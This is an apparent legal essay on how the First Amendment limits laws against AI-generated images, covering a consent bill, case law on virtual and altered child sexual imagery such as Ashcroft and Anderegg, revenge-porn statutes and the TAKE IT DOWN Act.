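The wording is easy to interpret. It excludes cartoons, because they are not realistic, but it makes no exceptions based on purpose. It applies even if no one intends to deceive, no one is harmed, and only one person sees the image. All the uses below violate it if the person shown has not consented.

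| Use of the model | Can the state forbid it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A news program reconstructs a mayor's ferry accident and labels the result | No | Reporting on a public event |
| A comedian shows a senator asleep in a bathtub full of cash | No | Satire |
| A studio makes a scene for a drama about a living banker | No | Drama, unless it defames the banker |
| A woman repairs a torn photograph of her grandparents' wedding | No | Harmless personal expression |
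| A tourist extends the edge of a beach photo that has strangers in it | No | Harmless personal expression |
| A campaign shows an opponent at a rally he never attended | Usually not | A political lie is not unprotected merely because it is false |
| A swindler sends a man a picture of his grandson in jail and asks for bail money | Yes | Fraud |
| A parent passes off a fake photo of a teacher buying drugs as real | Yes | Defamation, with the required fault |
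| A man sends his former wife a picture of her in a coffin, meaning to frighten her | Yes | True threat |
| A shop advertises watches with a fake photo of an actor wearing one | Probably | Misleading advertising |
| A man posts a fake nude of a coworker | Probably | Serious invasion of privacy, though courts are still working out the rules |

Counting the rows can't show whether the bill is overbroad, because each row stands for a different amount of speech. In *Stevens*, the size of the hunting market decided the case. Here the repaired wedding photo and the beach photo probably matter most, since people constantly edit ordinary pictures, many of which show someone who never agreed to the edit. The state could reply that fake nudes are common too, and after *Moody* the challenger would need usage figures to answer that. With reasonable figures, the bill very likely fails.

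The state's usual defenses would not save the bill. "Generate" has no established legal meaning limited to harmful images, so a court could not narrow the bill as Barrett narrowed the immigration law. An exemption for works of serious value would protect the news program and perhaps the drama, but not the beach photo. The state's best argument is that generating an image is not yet anyone's speech. Even if a court accepted that, the bill would still burden people who make images in order to publish them.

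The legislature can repair the bill in four steps.

If the bill forbids knowingly publishing or sending an image, rather than generating one, it no longer covers the wedding photo that is kept private, but it still covers the same photo sent to a family group chat.

The bill could require deception, so that it covers only images that show a person doing something that never happened, where the sender intends viewers to believe it did. That would exclude the satire, the drama, the labeled reconstruction and both family pictures. But it would still cover the campaign's rally picture and a man's fake photo of himself beside a soccer star, sent to impress his friends. The First Amendment protects many lies of that kind.

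The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained that California's election law went beyond fraud and defamation. The law required only that harm be "reasonably likely," while fraud requires that someone rely on the lie and be injured. It also let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue, although defamation law gives that claim to the person harmed. The consent bill should therefore apply only if an image defrauds someone or defames the person it shows, and only the injured person should be able to sue.

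Sexual images are better handled in a separate law, because a fake nude can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake, and a bill that requires deception would miss much of that harm. A separate law raises its own questions, including what state of mind it must require, which an appeals court may settle in the dispute over Minnesota's nudification ban, according to Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*.

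The revised bill reads: "No person may knowingly publish or send a realistic AI-generated image that shows an identifiable person doing something that did not happen, intending viewers to believe that it did, if the image defrauds a recipient or defames the person shown. Only a person injured in that way may sue."

The bill should now survive an overbreadth challenge. Its lawful applications include the bail swindle, the picture of the teacher, and the watch advertisement if it defrauds a buyer. The bill no longer covers the coffin picture, because the sender does not expect his former wife to believe she is dead, but the state can punish that under its laws on threats. A challenger would struggle to find protected speech that the bill still covers. It does not reach a news reconstruction with an honest mistake in it, for example, because the maker did not intend to deceive. "Defrauds" and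 "defames" also have settled legal meanings, so a court could resolve doubts about borderline cases as the justices did in *Hansen*.

However, the bill now forbids very little that fraud and defamation law did not already cover. The state would gain mainly from any new remedies the bill added, such as fixed damages for victims who cannot easily prove their losses.

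## Computer-generated sexual images of children

The Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is the leading precedent on pictures that look real but show something that never happened. The case was an overbreadth challenge to a federal ban on sexual images that appear to show children. The decision long predates today's image generators, but it still binds lower courts, and a legislature that wants to ban other synthetic images must account for its reasoning. It distinguishes virtual child imagery, which appears to show a child but depicts no real one, from child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which involves a real child. That distinction comes from older cases about obscenity and about abuse.

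### Obscenity, the home and the real child

*Miller v. California* (1973) supplies the definition of obscenity. A work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of the test:

1. The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. The work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the applicable law specifically defines that conduct.
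3. The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Jurors apply community standards to the first two parts of the obscenity test but not to the third, and judges can overrule a jury's finding that a work is obscene. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that the film *Carnal Knowledge* was not obscene, although a Georgia jury had convicted a theater manager for showing it.

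A state may ban the sale of obscene material, but under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) it may not punish someone merely for possessing that material at home. Police searching Robert Stanley's house found three reels of film, and a jury convicted him of possessing obscene matter. Georgia argued that it could protect people's minds from such material. The Court answered that a state has no business telling people what to read or watch in their own homes.

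The exception is narrow. Nobody has a right to buy obscene material, import it for private use or carry it across state lines, and the Court said in a footnote to *Stanley* that compelling reasons might override even the right to possess some materials. But in an August 2026 opinion, reproduced in full in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), an appeals court pointed out that the later Supreme Court cases narrowing *Stanley* all involved moving or supplying the material rather than simply having it at home.

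In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a New York ban on selling films and photographs of children under sixteen in sexual conduct, whether or not they were obscene. The state's highest court had struck the law down because it could cover medical books and educational works. The Supreme Court reasoned that such an image is a permanent record of a child's abuse, so each new copy adds to the injury, and that sales give people a financial motive to abuse more children. It thought the images had very little value, if any. It rejected the *Miller* obscenity test for these images because a film can have artistic merit and still have required the abuse of a child. The Court added that a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger, or simulate it.

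Eight years later, *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four photographs of adolescents in Clyde Osborne's house, and Osborne relied on *Stanley*. The Court replied that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploits children, whereas Georgia had been trying to control Stanley's mind. Ohio could reasonably expect that punishing possession would reduce demand. The Court also mentioned evidence that offenders use the images to seduce other children. After *Osborne*, a person could still lawfully keep an obscene film of adults at home, but a state could punish possession of a photograph of a child's abuse because of the harm to the child pictured.

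### *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*

Congress expected computers to produce convincing sexual images of children without using real children, so in 1996 it passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which widened the federal definition of child pornography. One new definition covered any sexually explicit picture whose subject "is, or appears to be," a minor. This included virtual images and, as FIRE's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* notes, films with adult actors who look like children. The other covered any sexually explicit image promoted or presented in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged both definitions on their face.

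The Supreme Court struck both down in a majority opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy. Neither definition used the *Miller* test, so a prosecutor did not have to show that a work offended any community's standards or lacked serious value. Kennedy noted that teenage sexuality is a theme of *Romeo and Juliet* and of two films that had recently won Academy Awards, *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. Under the Act, a person could go to prison for owning a film like these if it contained one explicit scene, whatever the merit of the rest.

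Because the Act was not an obscenity law, the government had to rely on *Ferber*. Kennedy answered that *Ferber* concerned how an image was made, and that nobody abuses a child to make a virtual one. He added that the Court in 1982 had allowed bans on images of real children partly because artists could still use simulation, which Congress had now made a crime too. The Court concluded that the speech the Act prohibited did not fit any existing category of unprotected speech.

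The government offered four reasons why virtual images were dangerous even though no child took part in making them.

The government argued that offenders could use the images to lure children. Justice Kennedy replied that offenders can misuse many innocent things that way, including cartoons, video games and candy. The government may punish an adult who gives unsuitable material to a child, but it may not ban what adults are entitled to see because a child might get hold of it.

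The government also argued that the images whet the appetites of people who are attracted to children and encourage them to commit abuse. Kennedy replied that a tendency to encourage crime falls short of incitement. He found only a "remote connection" between the images and any resulting abuse, and said the government would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to ban them on this ground. Better evidence of that connection might therefore support a ban today.

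The government's third reason was that if virtual and real images circulate together, only a ban on both can eliminate the real ones. Kennedy found this implausible. He reasoned that if buyers could not tell the difference, few producers would risk prison by abusing a real child when a computer image would sell just as well.

Finally, the government argued that prosecutors would struggle to prove that an image showed a real child once computers could generate realistic imitations. Kennedy wrote that this argument "turns the First Amendment upside down," because it would justify banning protected speech as a way to ban unprotected speech.

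Another defect of the second definition was that once someone had promoted a film as showing minors, anyone who later possessed it could be prosecuted, even if they had no part in the promotion.

Two justices who wrote separately were less willing than the majority to dismiss the problem of proof. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the Act was invalid, but noted that the government had cited no defendant who was acquitted by claiming that the images were computer-generated. If technology ever prevented prosecutions, he wrote, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating "some narrow category of 'lawful speech.'" Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have upheld the ban on virtual images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from," though she agreed that Congress could not ban films with young-looking adults.

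### How Congress redrafted the law

Congress responded a year later with the PROTECT Act of 2003. A Senate committee report, quoted in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), described the bill as written to work within the Court's limits and "not designed to challenge that decision in any way."

The Act replaced "appears to be" with a narrower definition that covers a computer image "indistinguishable from" one of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. A defendant escapes conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to make it. Prosecutors therefore no longer have to identify a child in every case. But this arrangement is constitutionally doubtful when the image really is virtual. Kennedy warned in 2002 that making defendants prove their speech is lawful raises serious difficulties. A person who downloaded an image from a stranger may have no idea how it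 was made.

Congress also created a new offense, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which does not require that the minor depicted exist. It covers any visual depiction, including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. In its main version, the image must show a minor in sexually explicit conduct and must also be obscene. Hall and Carpenter, who were defending a client convicted under the section, call it a "workaround," but they concede that most judges and juries would find the vast majority of such images obscene. If so, the obscenity requirement excludes very few of these images, and it limits this version of the offense to speech that the First Amendment does not protect, at least outside the home.

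Section 1466A has a second version that covers images of certain sexual acts if the image "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value," which is only one of the three parts of the *Miller* test. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial judge in Iowa held this version overbroad because it could cover work that is not obscene. A law that uses only part of the *Miller* test may therefore be unconstitutional.

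The PROTECT Act's third change was to the rule about promotion, or "pandering." Congress made it a crime to advertise, distribute or solicit material in a way that reflects the belief, or is meant to make someone else believe, that it shows a real child in sexually explicit conduct or is an obscene depiction of a minor. The Supreme Court upheld the offense 7–2 in *United States v. Williams* (2008). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect offers to supply something illegal or requests for it, even if the goods do not exist or are not what was promised.

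The 1996 definition applied to the film itself, no matter who owned it, whereas the 2003 offense applies only to the person who makes the offer or request. Someone who offers a virtual image that is not obscene, and honestly describes it as virtual, does not commit this crime. The dissenters, Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, feared that the law would still punish people over images that *Ashcroft* protects if they mistakenly believed the images were real. Scalia's answer is more convincing for sellers than for people who only request images, but the ruling lets prosecutors charge anyone who passes off an AI-generated image as a record of real abuse.

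### *United States v. Anderegg*

For two decades § 1466A mostly raised questions about drawings. The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) applied it to realistic images from an AI model. Meta, the owner of Instagram, had reported in October 2023 that an account appeared to have sent such images to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. A grand jury charged him with four crimes:

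- producing obscene images of minors,
- distributing them,
- transferring obscene material to a child under sixteen,
- possessing obscene images of minors.

No jury has heard the case, so the judges assumed that the allegations were true.

The government conceded that the charged images depict no actual child and that it cannot link them to one, so *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss both the production and possession charges. Judge James Peterson dismissed only the possession charge, holding that § 1466A was unconstitutional as applied to possessing obscene virtual images at home. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, all three appeals judges agreed with Peterson.

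Judge John Lee first considered whether *Stanley* covered the facts. The government argued that it did not, because the possession charge requires a link to interstate commerce. The link here was that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. Lee considered this link a technical requirement that gives Congress the power to legislate, rather than the wrong that the statute punishes. Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. At oral argument, the government had conceded that it would rely only on possession in the home to prove this charge.

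The government then argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. It cited the statement in *Williams* that the state may not punish "mere possession of obscene material involving adults." Lee read this as a loose summary of the older cases. In his view, *Stanley* depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

The government could still override the right if it had a compelling reason. It argued that virtual images help offenders groom children and make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that realistic fakes make it harder to prosecute people who possess real ones. Lee held that the Supreme Court had already rejected all of these arguments in 2002. He acknowledged that the court had "some misgivings" about applying *Ashcroft* to current technology, but a lower court may not discard a precedent because the technology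 has changed.

The government made little use of the opening Kennedy had left for stronger evidence. Lee found that its brief restated the arguments it had made in *Ashcroft*. The judges looked at some research themselves and called the results inconclusive. A 2021 report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during their offense. That figure covers only convicted offenders, so it cannot show that the images caused the conduct. It also is not specific to virtual images. An earlier commission report concluded that most research did not find that viewing such material causes people without other risk factors to commit sex offenses.

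One weak point in the opinion is that the images in *Ashcroft* were not necessarily obscene, so Kennedy was explaining why the government could not ban *protected* speech. The images in *Anderegg* are allegedly obscene, and obscene images have no First Amendment protection outside the home. Kennedy's answer to the problem of proof, that the state may not suppress lawful speech to reach unlawful speech, therefore fits them less well. A court could hold that the problem of proof is too weak a reason to ban a film like *Traffic* but strong enough to override the narrow right to keep obscene images at home. Lee noticed that § 1466A was limited to obscenity but did not think this changed the result. That was the cautious choice for a lower court, since *Stanley* already protected possession of obscene material at home, but it leaves the Supreme Court a way to reverse without overruling *Ashcroft*.

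Anderegg still faces trial on the other three charges. The production charge raises the question of whether a person has a right to make obscene material in private. Stanley had obtained his films from someone else, whereas a person with an AI model can make an image at home and never show it to anyone. The Supreme Court has said that the right to possess obscene material does not include a right to buy or transport it, but it has not said whether it includes a right to make it. The Seventh Circuit did not decide the question either, because only the government's appeal on the possession charge was before it. If Anderegg is convicted, he can raise the question then.

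If the production charge is valid, the ruling has little practical effect. Someone who makes an obscene virtual image is guilty of production, and someone who downloads one is guilty of receipt. The right to possess would then mainly help people whose images prosecutors cannot trace. The dismissed possession charge is also less serious than the others, because it has no minimum sentence, while production, distribution and receipt under § 1466A each carry at least five years in prison.

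Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined and Judge Doris Pryor did not. In it, he asked the Supreme Court for guidance "if an appropriate case should arise." He wrote that, according to some experts, what Thomas and O'Connor warned about may now be happening. He cited testimony from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that AI-generated images are adding to investigators' work, and a warning that offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse as computer-generated ones.

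By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the government had asked for a rehearing or petitioned the Supreme Court. The usual ninety-day period for a petition ended on November 23, but a justice can extend it by up to sixty days. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicted that the case would reach the Court. For now, the ruling binds federal judges only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

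### Why receipt is different

The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025) shows that a conviction for images of fictional children can depend on whether the charge requires obscenity. Officers in Arkansas found three anime drawings on Seaton's computer, and a jury convicted him of receiving obscene depictions of minors under § 1466A. It also convicted him of possessing child sexual abuse material that involved real children. Seaton argued that the drawings could not be criminal because they showed nobody real. In a short unpublished opinion, the court rejected this argument because obscenity has no First Amendment protection, whether the people in it are real or fictional. *Ashcroft* did not help Seaton because the 1996 Act had not required obscenity.

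The opinion does not mention *Stanley*. The court had little need to discuss it, because the right to keep obscene material at home has never included a right to obtain it. If the allegations against Anderegg are true, he and Seaton both had obscene images on a computer at home, but Seaton was convicted of acquiring them. In 2008, another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had also upheld a conviction for receiving obscene cartoons, in *United States v. Whorley*.

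Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to hear Seaton's case. They argued that a crude drawing, which no one could mistake for a photograph, should not be treated like AI-generated imagery. But § 1466A is an obscenity law, and *Miller* does not require a work to be realistic to be obscene. The argument would be good if the section's only purpose were to stop fakes from hiding real abuse, because a cartoon cannot do that. On April 20, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case (Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). This does not mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

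The two circuits have come closer to a conflict over possession itself. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit upheld the possession provision that the Seventh Circuit refused to apply to Anderegg. But as Midpage's *United States v. David Buie* explains, Buie challenged the provision on its face as overbroad and vague, whereas Anderegg challenged only its application to him. The rulings therefore conflict less directly than they appear to, which makes the case less urgent for the Supreme Court.

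### Altered images of real children

*Ashcroft* did not rule on a third kind of image, ordinary pictures of identifiable children altered to make the children appear to engage in sexual conduct. The 1996 Act also covered these images, but the Free Speech Coalition had not challenged that provision. Kennedy remarked that these images, which courts often call "morphed," are closer to the ones in *Ferber* than purely virtual images are, because they affect the interests of real children. The provision is still in force. It requires that the child be recognizable, for instance from the face, but prosecutors do not have to prove the child's name.

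Appeals courts have followed Kennedy's suggestion. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit upheld a conviction for possessing altered images of girls whose faces were recognizable. Nobody had abused the girls to make the pictures, but the court thought the pictures put the girls' reputations and emotional well-being at risk. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment does not protect such images.

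In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld a $300,000 award against Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness who had altered stock photographs of two real girls to make courtroom exhibits. He wanted to show that defendants could not tell real abuse material from fake, which he could have done with images of a virtual child. The girls' families sued on their behalf, and the court held that the pictures injured the girls even though Boland had made them for use in court.

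The Eighth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). It hesitated to call an altered image unprotected, because only adults had taken part in the sexual conduct, so it applied strict scrutiny. It still upheld a conviction for distribution, because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the child in the picture and no less restrictive way to do so. The choice of test may matter more for someone who keeps an altered image private. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the state could not punish mere possession of such images, reasoning that the harm to a child comes when others see them.

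*Zidel* is in the minority, and the federal courts' reasoning seems better suited to digital files, which are easily copied and hard to recall. The federal cases also apply readily to AI, because whether a real child can be recognized in an image matters more than whether a model made it. If someone uses a nudification tool on a photograph of a recognizable child and the result shows sexually explicit conduct as the statute defines it, the result is an altered image, even if the software generated most of it.

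### Do training images make every output harmful to a real child?

The strict division between real and virtual images rests on the assumption that virtual images can be made without real children. AI models complicate this because they are trained on existing pictures. Lee's concurrence cites research that found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. A researcher interviewed in Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* describes public models trained on explicit material and images of children, and says the two overlapped in some of the data. The child-protection group PACT relies on this in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026) to argue that such imagery is "not created in a vacuum."

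This could support two legal arguments. The first would treat each output as a further use of the abuse images in the training data, and so as a further injury to the children in them. *Ferber* offers some support, since the Court treated the circulation of an image as a new harm, but it was describing a record of a particular child's abuse. If a link through training were enough, a harmless landscape from the same model would also injure those children, and no one proposes banning that. The statute on altered images does not go as far as this theory either, since it requires a recognizable child. Anderegg's case shows the difficulty, because the government conceded that it could not connect his images to anyone.

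Lee suggested the other argument, based on demand. If people who want virtual images want models that have learned from real abuse, developers or users may seek out more real abuse material, and *Osborne* would then allow the state to act against the whole distribution chain. This argument is stronger because it would supply the direct connection to abuse that Kennedy found missing, but it needs evidence. Hundreds of images included by accident in a huge dataset do not show that anyone abused a child to train a model. The government had not raised the point in *Anderegg*, and Lee wrote that the record was insufficient to assess it.

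A legislature can act against the training itself without that evidence. Laws that *Osborne* allows already make it a crime to possess real abuse material. A rule requiring developers to search their datasets for it and remove it would be much easier to defend than a ban on outputs.

### Should the Supreme Court revisit *Ashcroft*?

Calls to revisit the 2002 decision began before *Anderegg*. In *Virtual Vice*, Wilder (2024) urged the Court to reassess it because of AI. After *Anderegg*, Lyons (2026) wrote in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined such images at their present scale, so their reasons at least deserve another look. PACT calls the precedent "dial-up-era jurisprudence." In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) urges the Court to clarify how the principles of obscenity and child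 pornography law apply to generative AI.

Their best evidence is that a factual assumption behind the law no longer holds. The 2003 Senate report found that a fully virtual image would be "prohibitively costly to produce" and would stay so for the foreseeable future. Congress could therefore assume that nearly every realistic image showed a real child. Hall and Carpenter, although they represented a defendant, accept that such images are now cheap and easy to obtain. Investigators who cannot tell virtual images from real ones may spend weeks looking for a victim who does not exist, which delays help for real victims. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* adds that courts and prosecutors must observe the constitutional differences between kinds of images, but that online platforms will probably ignore those differences and report every kind.

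Changes in technology affect some of Kennedy's answers more than others. His answer about luring children was that the state can punish the adult who does it, which is as true now as in 2002. His answer about encouragement relied on the weakness of the evidence, and the evidence the Seventh Circuit found is still weak. Better technology arguably strengthens his answer about the market, since people who want such images can now get convincing ones without anyone abusing a child. But both sides of that argument may have exaggerated the role of the market. The Senate report described the images as a byproduct of abuse and not the main reason for it. If that is right, neither allowing computer-generated substitutes nor banning them will stop most abuse.

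On the problem of proof, Thomas noted in 2002 that no defendant had won an acquittal by claiming that an image was virtual. If prosecutors could now show a series of such acquittals, they would have a serious argument for the narrow exception he described. The concurrence in *Anderegg* describes a real strain on investigators but identifies no such acquittals. *Anderegg* itself could not be an example, because the government agreed that the images were virtual.

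Opponents of change, such as FIRE, worry that a broader ban would cover protected work. FIRE argues that the 1996 Act was so broad that officials could have used it against protected work that only seems to show child pornography, and that the fight against exploitation should not sacrifice other liberties. The Court's later cases also make a new exception harder to justify. In *Stevens*, the animal cruelty case, the Court explained *Ferber* as an example of speech integral to a crime because the images come from illegal abuse, an explanation that does not fit virtual images.

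Overruling *Ashcroft* would also accomplish less than its critics suggest. The government can already prosecute people who distribute or receive obscene virtual images, and probably people who make them. It cannot prosecute people for virtual images that are not obscene, or for possessing obscene ones at home. The first group includes serious films and illustrated novels, which few of the critics want to ban. *Stanley* protects the second, but the Court could hold that *Stanley* does not extend to realistic obscene images of minors, which would be a much smaller change than overruling *Ashcroft*. It would still be a real loss of privacy, because *Stanley* limits what the state may do inside a person's home, and legislatures could later seek further exceptions.

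The same problem affects state laws. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* criticized a 2024 bill that covered AI-generated images only if they met the state's definition of obscenity. That limit resolves the objection based on *Ashcroft*, but not the one based on *Stanley* if the state prosecutes someone for images kept at home.

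The table shows what the Constitution allowed the government to punish as of December 2026. "Virtual" images depict no real child. For virtual images that are not obscene but look like photographs, federal law may still require the defendant to prove that no child was involved, and courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows that requirement.

| Act | Real child | Altered image of a recognizable child | Virtual and obscene | Virtual and not obscene |
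|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes (*Ferber*) | Yes, in appeals courts so far (*Boland*, a suit for damages) | Probably; the charge against Anderegg is pending | No (*Ashcroft*) |
| Distribution | Yes (*Ferber*) | Yes, in appeals courts so far (*Anderson*) | Yes (*Miller*) | No (*Ashcroft*), but offering it as real is a crime (*Williams*) |
| Receipt | Yes (*Osborne*'s reasoning) | Probably (*Hotaling*'s reasoning) | Yes (*Seaton*, *Whorley*) | No (*Ashcroft*) |
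| Possession at home | Yes (*Osborne*) | Usually (*Hotaling*, *Mecham*; contrary ruling in *Zidel*) | No in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*); unsettled elsewhere | No (*Ashcroft*) |

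## Sexual images of real adults made without consent

The First Amendment generally protects a sexual photograph of an adult unless it is obscene, and the reasoning that lets states ban images of abused children does not apply to it. Still, by 2019, 46 states and the District of Columbia had laws that punish people for sharing such photographs without the consent of the person shown, according to the Illinois opinion in *People v. Austin*. These are often called revenge-porn laws. Defendants in five states challenged them under the First Amendment, and the top court in each state upheld the law.

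| Case | Test | Elements that limited the law |
|---|---|---|
| *State v. VanBuren* (Vermont, 2018, amended 2019) | Strict scrutiny | The sharer knew there was no consent and intended to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce; a reasonable person would suffer harm; exceptions for public nudity and matters of public concern |
| *People v. Austin* (Illinois, 2019) | Intermediate scrutiny | The sharer obtained the image in circumstances a reasonable person would recognize as private, and knew or should have known there was no consent |
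| *State v. Casillas* (Minnesota, 2020) | Strict scrutiny | Intentional sharing; the sharer knew or should have known that the person expected privacy and had not consented; exemptions for speech such as journalism |
| *Ex parte Jones* (Texas, 2021) | Strict scrutiny | The image was private when the sharer obtained it; the sharer knew there was no consent or disregarded a substantial risk of it; the person was identified and harmed |
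| *State v. Katz* (Indiana, 2022) | Strict scrutiny | The sharer knew or should have known there was no consent, and either received the image directly from the person shown or recorded it in that person's presence |

In the Vermont case, a woman had sent nude photographs of herself to Anthony Coon over Facebook. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as his girlfriend, found them in his account, posted them publicly and tagged the woman. The trial judge dismissed the charge because the state had not explained why civil penalties would not be enough. On appeal, the state argued that such images are unprotected, either as obscenity or as an extreme invasion of privacy. The Vermont Supreme Court declined to recognize a new unprotected category before the US Supreme Court had done so, but it held that the statute survived strict scrutiny.

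VanBuren still was not convicted. According to Justia's *Vermont v. VanBuren*, prosecutors had no evidence that Coon had promised to keep the pictures private, or that he and the woman were close enough for her to expect him to. The ruling therefore protects only pictures that someone could reasonably expect to stay private. One dissenter thought even this went too far and objected to the state protecting people "from their own folly," Courthouse News reported.

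Illinois was the only one of the five to use a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny. Bethany Austin had seen another woman's nude pictures among her fiancé's messages, and sent some of them to his family after the engagement ended. The Illinois Supreme Court gave two reasons for its choice of test. First, it considered the statute content-neutral, because sharing the same picture is lawful if the person consents, and it compared the statute to laws against disclosing medical records or Social Security numbers. Second, it held that the pictures were a purely private matter, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than public debate.

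The claim of neutrality is doubtful because the Illinois court admitted that the statute targets sexual images on its face. The US Supreme Court had already held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law is content-based if it singles out a subject on its face, even if legislators had a benign purpose. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, nevertheless recommends *Austin* as a model, because strict scrutiny begins with a strong presumption against these laws.

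In 2018 an intermediate appeals court struck down the Texas law, partly because it could punish someone who forwarded a picture without knowing that it was private. Three years later, the state's highest criminal court upheld the law in an unpublished opinion, reading it to require that the sharer at least disregard a substantial risk that there was no consent.

Of the five laws, in the versions the courts upheld, only Vermont's required an intent to harm. The other four could be used against someone who shared a picture for money or to amuse friends, although Texas had already amended its law to add that requirement. All five versions required a lack of consent and covered only images that began in private.

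### Fabricated images reveal no private fact

A man Megan Hurley trusted nudified pictures of her and dozens of other women. In February 2026 she told Minnesota legislators that she had never taken or exchanged nude pictures, yet "there are convincing graphic images and videos of me online for forever." Her testimony appears in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

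This man did not reveal anything about Hurley's body, because the software invented the body he showed. The Illinois law as upheld would be hard to apply to him if he had started from a picture she posted publicly. The version of Indiana's law upheld in *Katz* covered only real recordings, though Indiana amended it in 2024 to include some AI-generated images. The Illinois court's comparison with medical records also fits poorly, because a fake nude is more like an invented diagnosis than a leaked one. The court's other reason, that the images add nothing to public debate, fits better. It holds for a fake nude of a coworker, though not for every fake nude of a senator.

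A state that wants to ban fabricated images therefore needs to identify a different harm, and four branches of law suggest one.

Defamation law applies if viewers believe the picture is real, since it then falsely implies that the person posed naked or had sex on camera. But a label reading "made with AI" may defeat the claim, even though it does little to reduce the person's humiliation.

The tort of false light lets people sue over a false and highly offensive public portrayal, even if it did not harm their reputation. It too depends on viewers being misled, and some states, including Minnesota, do not recognize it. In *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), a case about a real photograph of two women in a shower, Minnesota's highest court accepted several kinds of privacy claim but rejected false light, partly because of the risk to free speech.

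The right of publicity gives people some control over the use of their name and likeness. It usually covers commercial uses, so it is more useful to an actress suing a website that sells fake nudes of her than to a student whose classmates share fake nudes of her for free. If a state extended the right to every use of a face, it would also restrict caricature and news.

The injury is best described as harm to dignity, because it occurs whether or not anyone is fooled. But dignity is also the least established ground for restricting speech. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that Jerry Falwell, a famous preacher, could not recover damages for emotional distress over a parody that described him having sex with his mother, because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. Falwell was a public figure, however, and the parody was an obvious joke in print.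 The decision leaves room for a different rule on realistic sexual images of private people.

Appeals courts have upheld convictions for altered images of children partly because the images harm the children's reputation and feelings. Adults can suffer the same harm, but those courts also relied on the state's special duty to protect minors. For adults, the safest statute would probably cover only realistic images that are published without consent and unrelated to any public issue.

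### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult online without consent. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries," which are images that were made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. The maximum sentence for publishing an image of an adult is two years in prison. Threatening to publish one is also a crime.

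For a real image, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew or should have known that the person shown expected privacy. Congress did not require this for forgeries, which have no private origin. For both kinds, the image must not show a matter of public concern or something the person voluntarily exposed in public, and the publisher must have intended harm or caused it.

It is unclear whether the forgery offense covers a realistic image that is clearly labeled as fake. The definition depends on how a reasonable person would see the image "as a whole," which could include the label. If the label makes the image lawful, the offense mainly protects people from deception, a harm that courts are used to considering. Otherwise, the government would have to defend the offense on grounds of dignity.

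The Act's removal duty took effect a year after the criminal provisions. A platform that mainly hosts its users' posts must let people request the removal of intimate images of themselves. To make a valid request, a person must sign it, identify the image, and state that they believe in good faith that someone published it without their consent. The platform has 48 hours after receiving the request to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty.

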